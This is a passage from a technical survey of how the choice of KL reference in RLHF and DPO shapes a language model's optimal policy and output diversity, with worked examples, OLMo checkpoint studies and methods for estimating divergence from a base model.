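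MARA also depends on a reliable threshold. The extra reward is largest for the answers with the lowest probability under the reference. If a reward model wrongly scores a string of nonsense above the threshold, the new optimum makes that string as probable as any good answer, and the KL penalty no longer prevents this.

### The base model as reference

If the penalty measures divergence from the base model instead, the optimum is

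π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β)

When the penalty is measured from the base model, the SFT checkpoint does not appear in the formula for the optimal policy. It can still supply the starting weights, but if training reaches the optimum, the policy keeps only the effects of SFT that the reward also favours. Behaviour that demonstrations taught, such as answering a question instead of continuing it with more questions, then has to come from the base model or from the reward.

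Suppose the base model answers a question in 0.1% of its samples and SFT raised this to 99%. For a policy penalized against the base model to reach 99%, the reward for answering has to exceed the reward for not answering by 11.5β, or 0.58 at β = 0.05. That gap is not large, but a reward model trained mainly on the SFT checkpoint's answers has had few training examples that ignore the question, so it may score such texts wrongly. For a formatting marker with a base probability of e^−100, reaching a probability of even one half requires a gap of 100β, or 5 at the same β.

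### Both models as references

A penalty can also combine the two divergences, with weight w on KL to SFT and 1 − w on KL to base. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* derives the exact optimum for any number of references. For these two it is

π*(y|x) ∝ πS(y|x)^w × π0(y|x)^(1−w) × exp(r(x,y)/β)

The product of the first two factors, rescaled to sum to 1, is a weighted geometric mean of the models. The proof uses the fact that the weighted sum of the two divergences equals the policy's divergence from this geometric mean plus a constant, so the problem reduces to one with a single reference model.

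We can also write the first two factors as π0 × (πS/π0)^w. The weight w therefore scales the extra reward that SFT contributes, from none at w = 0 to all of it at w = 1.

At w = 1/2, the favourite's odds against each other answer fall from 93:1 to 9.6:1, the square root. The geometric mean gives the favourite 0.58 and each other answer 0.06, so the effective number of answers is 4.5. The reward gap needed to overturn the favourite also halves, to 0.11 at β = 0.05. The constant in the identity is 0.53 nats, so no policy can have a lower average divergence from the two models.

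Before the exact solution was known, Le and colleagues maximized a lower bound on the same objective, using a harmonic mean. In the example, their approximation gives 4.0 effective answers, compared with 4.5 for the exact solution.

The paper argues for using several references partly because a single one limits diversity. Its own analysis gives a reason for caution, because the optimum excludes any answer that even one reference excludes. A very low probability under either model also makes the geometric mean very small. An answer with a probability of 0.1 under the base model and e^−40 under the SFT checkpoint has a geometric mean of about e^−21 before rescaling. With forward KL, which averages over the references' answers, the combined reference is an ordinary average, and the same answer would have a probability of about 0.05.

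Tempering the SFT checkpoint, which means raising its probabilities to a power below 1, also weakens its preferences. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) studies optima in which the reference's probabilities have an exponent. An exponent of 1 gives the standard optimum, and an exponent of 0 removes the reference. In the example, an exponent of 1/2 on the SFT checkpoint gives the same combined reference as equal weights on the two models, but only because the base model is uniform. Over real text, tempering raises the relative probability of every unlikely string, including nonsense, whereas combining the checkpoint with the base model mostly raises the probability of strings that resemble pretraining text.

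A broader reference does not always produce a more diverse optimum. Suppose that one of the seven rarer answers is slightly better than all the others, and β = 0.05. The optimum then has the following effective number of answers:

| Extra reward of the better answer | SFT checkpoint as reference | Both, equally weighted | Base model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
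| 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

When the better answer earns an extra reward of 0.2, the order reverses, and using the SFT checkpoint as reference gives more varied output. The checkpoint's favourite answer starts with a high probability, which partly offsets the better answer's extra reward, so both remain common. The base model gives no answer such an advantage, so the better answer ends up with 89% of the probability. Using the base model as reference therefore preserves variety among answers with nearly equal rewards, but when rewards differ more, it increases the reward's effect on the output.

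### Reference and starting point

All of this describes the optimum. A training run may stop well short of it, and then the starting model also affects the result. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that the reference is usually a frozen copy of the starting model. Replacing the SFT checkpoint with the base model therefore often changes both the reference and the starting point, which makes their effects easy to confuse.

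The starting point matters even without a penalty. At β = 0, every distribution over the highest-scoring answers is optimal, so the formula no longer picks one. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of answers the policy has sampled. In the example, a batch of 16 samples from the SFT checkpoint has a 15% chance of containing a given rarer answer, compared with 88% for a batch from the base model. The policy would eventually sample a 1-in-100 answer, but training could end long before it sampled one with a probability of e^−100.

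Lambert adds that sampling from the policy itself biases reinforcement learning towards solutions with a small KL from the starting model, with or without a KL penalty. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives a related result in a simplified theoretical set-up, where correct answers that are more probable under the starting model are more likely to gain probability, and gain more when they do.

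Training can also produce a policy narrower than the optimum. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), a toy policy had three equally correct outputs, with starting probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1. Under GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each sampled answer against the average of its group, nearly all the probability moved to one output. When the three outputs started with equal probability, one still came to dominate in each of five runs. It was the same output in three runs, and each of the other two dominated once. Expected reward did not favour any of these outcomes, but chance differences in the samples gave one output an early lead, which further training enlarged.

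A similar pattern appears in a language-model experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to generate 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. GX-Chen and colleagues present this as support for their theory, but under the formula, equal rewards preserve the reference's odds, so a modest preference should stay modest. The reference can explain why most runs ended on 1, but the training process is the likelier cause of the runs that ended on 2. With MARA, which changes only the rewards, the model continued to generate both numbers in many runs.

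The 100-output toy problems separate the influence of the starting policy from that of the reference. Every policy started from a uniform distribution and was penalized against a non-uniform reference. The trained policies still favoured the outputs that the reference favoured, so the penalty can give a policy a preference that it did not start with.

A broader starting point helps only if it already produces some good answers. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models to write formal descriptions of business processes, with and without SFT on the task first. Both models were already instruction-tuned, so even the runs without SFT did not start from a true base model. Without SFT, Llama's samples were so uniformly poor that ranking them gave the algorithm only noise, and its score for correct syntax ended at 0.664.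 Qwen without SFT reached 0.928 under one of the reward functions, higher than any run that began with SFT.

Reinforcement learning can make a model more accurate without widening the range of problems it can solve. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) note in *SAGE* that training on automatically checked answers reliably raises the chance that a single sample is correct, but often brings no comparable gain in the chance of getting at least one correct answer from many samples. We would expect this if training mainly reweights solutions that the starting model already produces.

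The reference can also change during a run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training in which the developers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy, so that the penalty would not hold back further improvement. If each stage reached its optimum, the result after k stages would be

π ∝ πS × exp(k × r/β)

This is the optimum for a single stage with β divided by k. Moving the reference forward gives the reward more weight, but answers with equal rewards still have the same odds relative to each other as under the SFT checkpoint.

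A very narrow reference can also disrupt training. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied policies for control tasks. In its experiments, the reference's average action stayed fixed at a level that achieved 60% of the best performance, and only the spread around it was reduced. As the spread approached zero, the KL penalty and the gradients became extremely large, and learning slowed or failed. The result does not carry over directly to language models, which choose among discrete tokens, but good alternatives also incur large penalties when the checkpoint gives them tiny probabilities.

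### Direct preference optimization

The same penalized objective underlies both PPO and DPO, as *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) notes. Rearranging the optimum expresses the difference in reward between a preferred answer yw and a rejected answer yl through the policy itself:

r(yw) − r(yl) = β × (log[π*(yw)/πS(yw)] − log[π*(yl)/πS(yl)])

DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and trains the policy to predict which answer people chose. In theory, with enough comparisons covering all the answers, the policy reaches the same π* and inherits the same odds between tied answers.

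DPO's loss depends on how far each answer has moved from its probability under the reference. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that DPO therefore does not guarantee that the preferred answer ends up more probable than the rejected one. Suppose labelers prefer one of the rarer answers to the most probable one. If training raises the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by 2, the pair is ranked correctly by DPO's measure, but the rejected answer is still about 13 times as probable.

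DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, so the checkpoint can also limit DPO through the data. If a developer drew both answers in each pair from the SFT checkpoint in the example, 87% of the pairs would contain the same answer twice, leaving labelers nothing to compare.

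## How much diversity is gone before preference tuning begins

In theory, a policy penalized against the SFT checkpoint keeps the checkpoint's relative probabilities of equally good answers, so any diversity SFT removed among those answers stays lost. Researchers who sampled released models after each training stage found that SFT had removed between 15% and 62% of the base model's diversity, depending on the model, the training data and the measure. In most of their comparisons, SFT removed more than preference tuning did.

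Earlier work often took the SFT checkpoint as its baseline. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2024) compared an SFT model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at β = 0.05 and with best-of-n, which draws n samples and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. RLHF reduced diversity both among answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts. This is good evidence that preference tuning narrows a model, but the comparison cannot show how much diversity the SFT model had already lost because it does not include the pretrained base model.

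Measuring the loss of diversity requires the base model, the SFT checkpoint and every later checkpoint from the same training run. Most developers do not release the intermediate checkpoints, but OLMo's developers do, so most of the evidence comes from the open OLMo models.

### Three lines of training from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, each with about 7 billion parameters and all descended from one base model. The Think line is trained to write out its reasoning before answering, and the Instruct line to answer directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning (RL) with automatically checked rewards. The third line, RL-Zero, consists of six models trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

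The 15 tasks covered summarization, code, reasoning, instruction following, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. Each model gave 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6. For the Think models, the diversity measurement excludes the reasoning before the final answer. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

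| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

In the Think line, SFT accounts for the entire net loss of diversity, because the small changes at DPO and RL cancel out. The demonstrations were about 2.3 million reasoning traces from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. SFT trains a model to match its demonstrations, so if the two teachers answer in similar ways, the student will too. Karouzos and colleagues consider this the likely cause of the loss.

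The Instruct figure is harder to interpret because it reflects two rounds of SFT. The developers trained Instruct-SFT from Think-SFT rather than from the base model, using about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. The first round cut average diversity to 38% of the base model's, and the second raised it to 62%. Embedding distance rose on 13 of the 15 tasks. SFT can evidently restore diversity as well as remove it, depending on the demonstrations.

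DPO then removed 23 points from the Instruct line, more than a third of what was left, and about a tenth of what was left in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that a narrow checkpoint leaves DPO little to change, since the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what the model already produces. A checkpoint with more spread has more uncommon answers for DPO to suppress.

The Instruct and Think lines differ in their preference pairs and starting checkpoints as well as their demonstrations, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the demonstrations. Instruct, which had the broader demonstrations, was much more diverse than Think before preference tuning but slightly less diverse afterward.

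The averages also hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | −20 | −53 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | −60 | −8 | −9 | −63 |
| Algebra (MATH) | −63 | +5 | −10 | −42 |
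| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | −39 | +21 |

SFT reduced diversity more than DPO did on every task in the Think line and on nine of the 15 in the Instruct line. Those nine include stories and contested topics, where people are most likely to want variety. On GSM8K, DPO increased the Instruct model's diversity, but RL then reduced it by 37 points, the largest loss at any RL stage.

RL-Zero shows that a model can remain about as varied as its base model after reinforcement learning, even without a KL penalty. But most of these models improved much less than the final Think model. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Some of their 93% retention of diversity reflects how little they changed.

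Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering was making Think's answers alike. They suppressed the reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block, and concluded that diversity did not recover. Their averages support this on the 12 tasks outside summarization, where embedding distance never rose by more than 0.05.

Their conclusion doesn't mention that summarization is an exception. Without its reasoning, Think-SFT's embedding distance on CNN/DailyMail rose from 0.083 to 0.249, close to the base model's 0.279. But the summaries also got worse, with the judge preferring them to the reference summaries 56% of the time, down from 97%. At least some of the variety that returned probably came from poor summaries.

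### The same stages in other studies

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. They drew 50 samples per prompt at temperature 1.0 on a story-writing task. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. SFT caused the larger reduction in the 7-billion-parameter model and DPO in the 13-billion-parameter model, whether the DPO figures are percentages of the base model's branching factor or of the SFT checkpoint's.

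In a separate set of checkpoints from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Training the SFT checkpoint further with either DPO or PPO lowered it to 2.17, so SFT accounted for 90% of the decline. Iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects preferences on the model's latest outputs, lowered the branching factor less.

Even the small second step matters for long texts. A drop in the branching factor from 2.35 to 2.17 means about 0.08 nats less entropy per token. Over 100 tokens this adds up to 8 nats, which divides the effective number of texts by about 3,000. Most of those texts may be rewordings of one another, since the branching factor counts every difference in wording.

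Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured diversity by giving a scoring model, Qwen2.5-3B, several answers to the same prompt and measuring how surprising it found the last one given the earlier ones. If the answers are alike, the earlier ones make the last one easy to predict. They then multiplied this surprise by a measure of how plausible each answer was on its own, so that random text would not count as diverse.

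They applied this score to OLMo 2 7B, with ten samples per prompt at temperature 1.0. On 150 general instructions, the average score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RL. On 39 prompts from NoveltyBench, a benchmark for varied answers, the averages at the same stages were 0.481, 0.369, 0.312 and 0.303. SFT accounted for 76% of the total decline on the general instructions and 63% on the NoveltyBench prompts.

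However, the score can also fall because each answer is easier to predict by itself, even if the answers are no more similar than before. In a test on sets of answers written by people, it separated high-diversity from low-diversity sets with at most 85% accuracy, while a sentence-embedding measure reached 90%.

The next table collects these results. Losses are percentages of the base model's score, except for Yang and colleagues' OLMo 2 results, which are shown as reported.

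| Study | Model | Prompts | Measure | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Think | 15 tasks | Embedding distance | −62 | −4 |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 15 tasks | Embedding distance | −38 | −23 |
| Yang and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | Stories | Branching factor | −42 | −21 |
| Yang and colleagues | OLMo 2 13B | Stories | Branching factor | −15 | −26 |
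| Yang and colleagues | RLHFlow/OpenRLHF | Stories | Branching factor | −42 | −4 |
| Khoriaty and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | General instructions | Conditional surprise | −32 | −9 |
| Khoriaty and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | NoveltyBench | Conditional surprise | −23 | −12 |

The percentages are not on a common scale, so a loss of 42% in branching factor is not twice as bad as a loss of 21% in embedding distance. We can, however, compare which stage reduced diversity more within each row. West and Potts's random-integer test is consistent with most of the table, since the Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint's outputs were already far from uniform.

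### Why some studies find a larger loss at DPO

*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) sampled stories from every stage of OLMo 2 7B and an earlier OLMo model and found that DPO reduced diversity the most. SFT also reduced it, and the final RL stage had little effect. Yang and colleagues and Khoriaty and colleagues found a larger loss at SFT in the same OLMo 2 7B checkpoints, so the disagreement must come from how the researchers prompted the models and measured the results, not from differences in training.

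One likely reason is that the 50 samples for each prompt started from 50 different openings. Base models often respond to a request for a story with repetitive text or something that is not a story. To prevent this, Peeperkorn and colleagues took 50 human-written stories for each of 53 writing prompts and gave the models the first 20 tokens of each story to continue.

This makes the comparison fairer, but it also hides two effects of SFT. The base model's sample now contains few outputs that aren't stories, so the comparison leaves out SFT's role in removing them. The models also don't generate the openings of their stories, where tuning may reduce diversity most. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor at the start of an answer could fall from about 12 in a base model to 1.2 in its tuned version, compared with a two- to fivefold drop over whole answers.

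Another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests why openings matter. They had the base model Llama-3-70B write answers, but whenever it gave no next token a high probability, a small instruction-tuned model supplied one word. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the branching factor then dropped. Yang and colleagues infer that the base model already contains narrow continuations and that a few conventional opening words are enough to trigger them. The result is partly built into the experiment, which removes choices where the base model had the most of them. Still, if SFT mainly teaches a model how to begin, a test that supplies the beginning will understate SFT's effect.

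The choice of metric probably matters too. DPO's larger effect was clearest on recall and MAUVE, two scores that compare the model's stories with human ones, pooled across all prompts. Recall is the share of human stories that fall within the region covered by the model's stories in embedding space. MAUVE measures how closely the two collections match, and it reflects quality as well as variety. Both scores can fall if DPO gives the model's stories a different style from the human ones, which amateurs wrote on Reddit, even if the model's stories differ from each other as much as before.

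Style is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that precision rose for instruction-tuned models in general, meaning that a larger share of their stories fell within the region covered by human stories. If a model's stories stay within that region but cover less of it, the model has become narrower.

Zhang and colleagues (2025) also give a reason to expect DPO to narrow stories. In *Verbalized Sampling*, they argue that preference data have a typicality bias, a tendency for people to favour text that seems familiar. Khoriaty and colleagues predicted on this basis, before running their tests, that DPO would reduce diversity, and they found a loss on both sets of prompts.

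Prompt format can instead inflate the diversity loss attributed to SFT. Tuned models normally receive a prompt inside a chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, while base models receive plain text. If a study introduces the template at the SFT stage, its measure of SFT's effect includes the template's effect. Peeperkorn and colleagues gave the fully tuned versions of five models both kinds of prompt. The tuned models were less diverse than their base models even with plain text, and the template usually reduced diversity further.

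Sampling temperature may explain part of the particularly large loss of diversity during SFT in Olmo 3. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6, while the other three studies used 1.0. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the tokens that are already most likely. If each answer in the eight-answer example is a single token, a temperature of 0.6 raises the SFT checkpoint's probability for its most likely answer from 0.93 to 0.996 and reduces its effective number of answers from 1.5 to 1.03, while the uniform base model's effective number stays at eight.

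Real base models are not uniform, so a low temperature narrows their output as well. Karouzos and colleagues found that the base model's embedding distance was 11% lower on average at their settings than at its recommended settings. They did not make this comparison for the SFT checkpoints, so we don't know whether the measured loss would be larger or smaller at temperature 1.0.

N-gram scores might not show a loss of diversity. On the story task, Olmo 3's n-gram score rose while its embedding distance fell, and most of each change came at SFT. Base models sometimes repeat themselves within a text, which lowers the n-gram score without making different texts more alike.

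The contrast between the two sizes of OLMo 2 is harder to explain, since Yang and colleagues used the same task and metric for both. They suggest that the effect of each stage depends on model size and the details of training. With only one training run at each size, we cannot tell whether size itself caused the difference.

### Lost alternatives or lost mistakes

A model's outputs usually become less diverse when it stops making mistakes, and few people would object to that. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that quality control explains much of the apparent loss of diversity. If they are right, a large drop at SFT may mostly reflect the model learning to answer the question.

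Karouzos and colleagues tested this with quality-filtered diversity, which measures diversity among correct answers only. They used tasks where a program can check the answers, and included only prompts for which a model gave at least two correct ones. The last column below divides the drop in diversity among correct answers by the drop among all answers, using their published averages for Think-SFT.

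| Task | All answers: base → SFT | Correct answers: base → SFT | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.061 | 0.135 → 0.060 | 68% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 → 0.054 | 0.119 → 0.051 | 74% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.107 | 0.145 → 0.080 | 71% |
| Python problems (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.081 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 66% |
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.191 | 0.333 → 0.180 | 97% |

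On these five tasks, most of the diversity loss remains after wrong answers are removed. Karouzos and colleagues report lower shares for the loss over all of post-training: 57–64% on mathematics, 83% on IFEval and 38% on MBPP. Ratios of their averages for the final models are also higher than the shares they report, at 62–65% on MBPP. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but by both calculations, more than half of the loss on mathematics and IFEval comes from narrowing among correct answers.

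HumanEval, another set of programming problems, gives the opposite result. Between the base model and Instruct-SFT, embedding distance fell from 0.411 to 0.112 among all answers, but only from 0.123 to 0.109 among correct ones. The correct programs did not become less varied in structure, so almost all the diversity that SFT removed here seems to have come from incorrect answers.

Even this result is uncertain, because the base model solved only 14% of the HumanEval problems in 16 attempts, while Instruct-SFT solved 96%. The base model's score for correct answers therefore comes from a small and presumably easier group of problems, which may have fewer different solutions. GSM8K allows a fairer comparison, because both models solved about 95% of the problems at least once.

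Wrong answers can also hide a lack of variety among correct ones. RL-Zero training on code raised one model's single-attempt success rate on HumanEval from under 2% to 67%. The model's embedding distance over all answers was 0.439, slightly above the base model's, but among correct answers it was only 0.071, lower than for the base model or Instruct-SFT.

A model's answers can improve without becoming less varied. The RL-Zero model trained to follow instructions satisfied the constraints in IFEval 60% of the time, up from 45% for the base model, and the embedding distance among its correct answers rose from 0.333 to 0.371. Instruct-SFT reached 79%, but the embedding distance among its correct answers was only 0.171.

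Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) found that preference-tuned models have more diversity among high-quality outputs in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. This may seem to conflict with the results above because measured diversity can depend on whether the measure also gives a higher score to models that produce good outputs more often.

Suppose a base model solves a problem 10% of the time and divides its correct answers evenly among four methods. A tuned model solves it 90% of the time but uses only two of those methods. In 16 samples, the base model produces 1.3 different correct methods on average and the tuned model produces 2.0. In 200 samples, the base model produces nearly all four, while the tuned model still produces only two. The tuned model gives a user more useful variety in a small sample, even though SFT or preference tuning has removed half of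 the methods.

The Olmo 3 results show the same advantage in small samples. On the geometry problems, the base model answered 50% of the questions correctly at least once in 16 attempts. Think-SFT did so for 60% and Instruct-SFT for 61%, despite their lower diversity. But on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell from 29% for the base model to 22% for Think-SFT and 24% for Instruct-SFT. If a model's most likely answer is a popular misconception, more samples will mostly repeat it.

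Variety among correct answers can also help when a program samples repeatedly and takes the most common answer. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each solved about 49% of the algebra problems in one attempt. One was the final Think model with its reasoning suppressed, and the other was an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Choosing the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not prove that diversity caused the larger gain.

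None of these checks works for stories or contested questions, which have no correct answer. A language-model judge chose Think-SFT's stories over the base model's 97% of the time, but the effective number of dissimilar stories in a set of 16 fell from 6.9 for the base model to 2.9 for Think-SFT. The judge compared one story from each model at a time, so its choices could not reflect how much Think-SFT's stories resembled one another.

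A loss of diversity can make DPO look worse than it is when quality improves at the same time. On CNN/DailyMail, the judge preferred Instruct-SFT's summaries to the reference summaries 20% of the time, and Instruct-DPO's 95% of the time. DPO also removed 53 points of diversity, but many of the varied summaries it eliminated were probably bad. On the story task, by contrast, Instruct-SFT already won 93% of its comparisons with the base model, and most of the diversity had disappeared before DPO started.

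## Measuring divergence from the base model in practice

Anyone with the weights of a tuned model and its base model can estimate KL to base, but the result depends on the prompt given to the base model. A tuned model can also be far from the base model without losing any output diversity.

### From samples to an estimate

One set of samples is enough for both divergences:

1. Sample answers from the policy for a fixed set of prompts, at temperature 1 and without discarding unlikely tokens.
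2. Run each answer, token for token, through the policy, the SFT checkpoint and the base model, and record the log-probability that each model gives to every token.
3. Add up the log-probabilities of each answer under each model. Subtract the base model's total from the policy's to get the log-ratio for KL to base, and the SFT checkpoint's total from the policy's to get the log-ratio for KL to SFT.
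4. Average each log-ratio over answers and prompts.

In his lecture, Lambert gives code for a policy and one reference model. Adding a second reference model requires only one more scoring pass. He also mentions mismatches between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model, which are a good reason to rescore the policy's answers in step 2 instead of reusing the probabilities recorded during sampling.

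The plain average of log-ratios is unbiased but noisy, and on a small sample it can be negative, although the true divergence cannot. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes a steadier estimate from the same samples. It computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary at each position of a sampled answer, then adds up these divergences. The resulting estimate is never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the plain average.

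In one test, a GPT-2 model was trained on film reviews and then tuned with DPO to write positive ones. Its divergence from the model before DPO tuning was 6.76 nats. With one answer for each of 512 prompts, the plain average had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats, and the exact per-token version had 0.11. The r − 1 − log r estimator, which is supposed to be less noisy than the plain average, gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54.

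That estimator is a particularly poor choice for KL to base. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that it can have severe bias or infinite variance when two models tend to give very different answers. If every sampled answer is e^10 times as probable under the policy as under the base model, the plain log-ratio gives 10 nats, but r − 1 − log r gives 9. The estimator relies on r averaging 1, but the policy almost never produces the answers that would raise the average to 1.

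### Length and temperature

KL divergence adds up over tokens, so it usually grows with length. Ziegler and colleagues' targets for short continuations work out to 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. At the same rates, a 500-token answer would be 125 or 208 nats from the reference.

Dividing by length makes answers of different lengths easier to compare, but the result depends on how the average is taken. Suppose a 100-token answer has a log-ratio of 10 nats and a 900-token answer has one of 18. The average per answer is 14 nats. Pooling all the tokens gives 0.028 nats per token, while averaging the two answers' own rates gives 0.06. Only the per-answer average of 14 nats estimates the KL divergence over whole answers. A policy can also lower its per-token figure by adding filler that is equally predictable under both models, so it is best to report the per-answer average along with the average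 length.

We have to score the checkpoint at the same temperature we use for sampling. In the eight-answer example, the SFT checkpoint's KL to base is 1.69 nats at temperature 1. If we sample at 0.6 and also score the checkpoint at 0.6, we get 2.05 nats, the divergence of the answers a user would see. If we sample at 0.6 but score at 1, we get 1.99, which is not the KL to base of either distribution. The same mismatch would give a KL to SFT of exactly zero, even though sampling at 0.6 moves the output 0.06 nats from the checkpoint.

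### Which prompt the base model receives

The base model can receive a question in the tuned model's chat template, on its own, or after a few worked examples (a few-shot prompt). Each prompt produces a different distribution over answers, so "KL to base" can mean at least three different quantities for the same pair of models.

Changing the base model's prompt from p to q raises KL to base by

average, over the policy's answers, of [log π0(y|p) − log π0(y|q)]

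The policy's own probabilities cancel, so the change depends only on how the base model responds to the two prompts. Suppose again that the base model answers a bare question in 0.1% of its samples, but in 90% after a few examples. If the policy always answers and the relative probabilities of the base model's answers stay the same, the few-shot prompt lowers the KL to base by log 900, or 6.8 nats, without any change to the policy.

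Amini and colleagues note that some researchers use this effect deliberately, measuring a prompt's influence by the KL divergence between a model's outputs with and without it. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) makes this comparison for Qwen3-0.6B, with and without extra text before the prompt. The weights are the same in both cases, so all of the divergence comes from the added text.

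The best of the three prompts depends on the purpose of the measurement. Using the policy's chat template gives both models the same input, so any divergence must come from their weights. A training program that used the base model as its reference would normally do the same. But the base model may have seen few such templates in pretraining, in which case part of the divergence will reflect its poor handling of unfamiliar input. Few-shot examples show the base model what kind of answer to give, but they may also bias it towards their own style and length and make its output less varied. Rescoring takes little compute, so a study can report KL to base under two prompts to show how much the choice matters.

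A chat model typically ends its answer with a special marker that the base model would rarely produce, so this one token can add many nats to the measured divergence. Researchers should state whether they scored the marker or replaced it with the base model's own end-of-text token.

### A new format and a lost answer

Lambert says that a very large KL during training usually means a bug or a broken model. That is a reasonable rule when the reference is the model from which training started, but a large KL to base may only mean that the policy has learned a new format. To see why, we can write the divergence as

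KL(π || π0) = cross-entropy − entropy of π

The cross-entropy is the average of −log π0(y) over the policy's answers, and it measures how improbable those answers are under the base model. KL to base rises if the policy's answers become less typical of the base model, or if they become less varied while remaining equally typical.

Suppose the base model gives eight answers with equal probability in any format, and uses one particular format with probability e^−10, about 1 in 22,000. Policy C always uses that format and still gives all eight answers equally often. Policy D keeps the base model's usual format but always gives the same answer.

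| | Effective number of answers | Cross-entropy (nats) | Entropy (nats) | KL to base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy C | 8 | 12.08 | 2.08 | 10 |
| Policy D | 1 | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |

Policy C is almost five times as far from the base model as Policy D, yet it has lost no diversity, while Policy D has lost all of it. Reversing the direction of the divergence would not help, because the forward KL, KL(π0 || π), is infinite for both policies. Each has stopped producing texts that the base model produces.

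The chain rule for KL divergence separates the two kinds of change:

KL(π || π0) = KL between the formats + average KL between the answers within each format

The average is over the formats the policy uses. For policy C the two parts are 10 and 0, and for policy D they are 0 and 2.08.

This split is easy to compute if the format is a fixed opening, such as a standard first line. The log-ratios of the opening tokens give the format part, and those of the remaining tokens give the rest. The split is harder to compute if the format runs through the whole text, as bullet points or a formal tone do. We then need a rule that assigns every text to a format, and the base model's total probability for each format. If that probability is e^−10, we would need to sample about 22,000 base-model answers to find one example, and about two million to find 100.

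Even an exact split does not separate wanted changes from unwanted ones. If only one of the eight answers is correct and policy D always gives it, its 2.08 nats of divergence reflect an improvement. The entropy figures have the same limitation, because some of the base model's spread may consist of mistakes. Finding out whether entropy has fallen also requires samples from the base model to estimate its entropy.

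Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, give evidence that a KL penalty does not separate helpful changes from harmful ones either. They trained instruction-tuned models on mathematics and code, then measured changes in other behaviour, such as truthfulness and refusal of harmful requests. SFT produced helpful and harmful changes in about equal measure. In two of the models, adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.5 reduced the average size of the changes from 4.68 to 2.29 percentage points, pulling scores back towards the starting model whether they had improved or worsened.

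### How far SFT and reinforcement learning move a model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same new tasks. Its "base model", Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, had already been instruction-tuned, so the results do not measure divergence from a pretrained model. The paper also used forward KL, averaged over the starting model's answers instead of the tuned model's.

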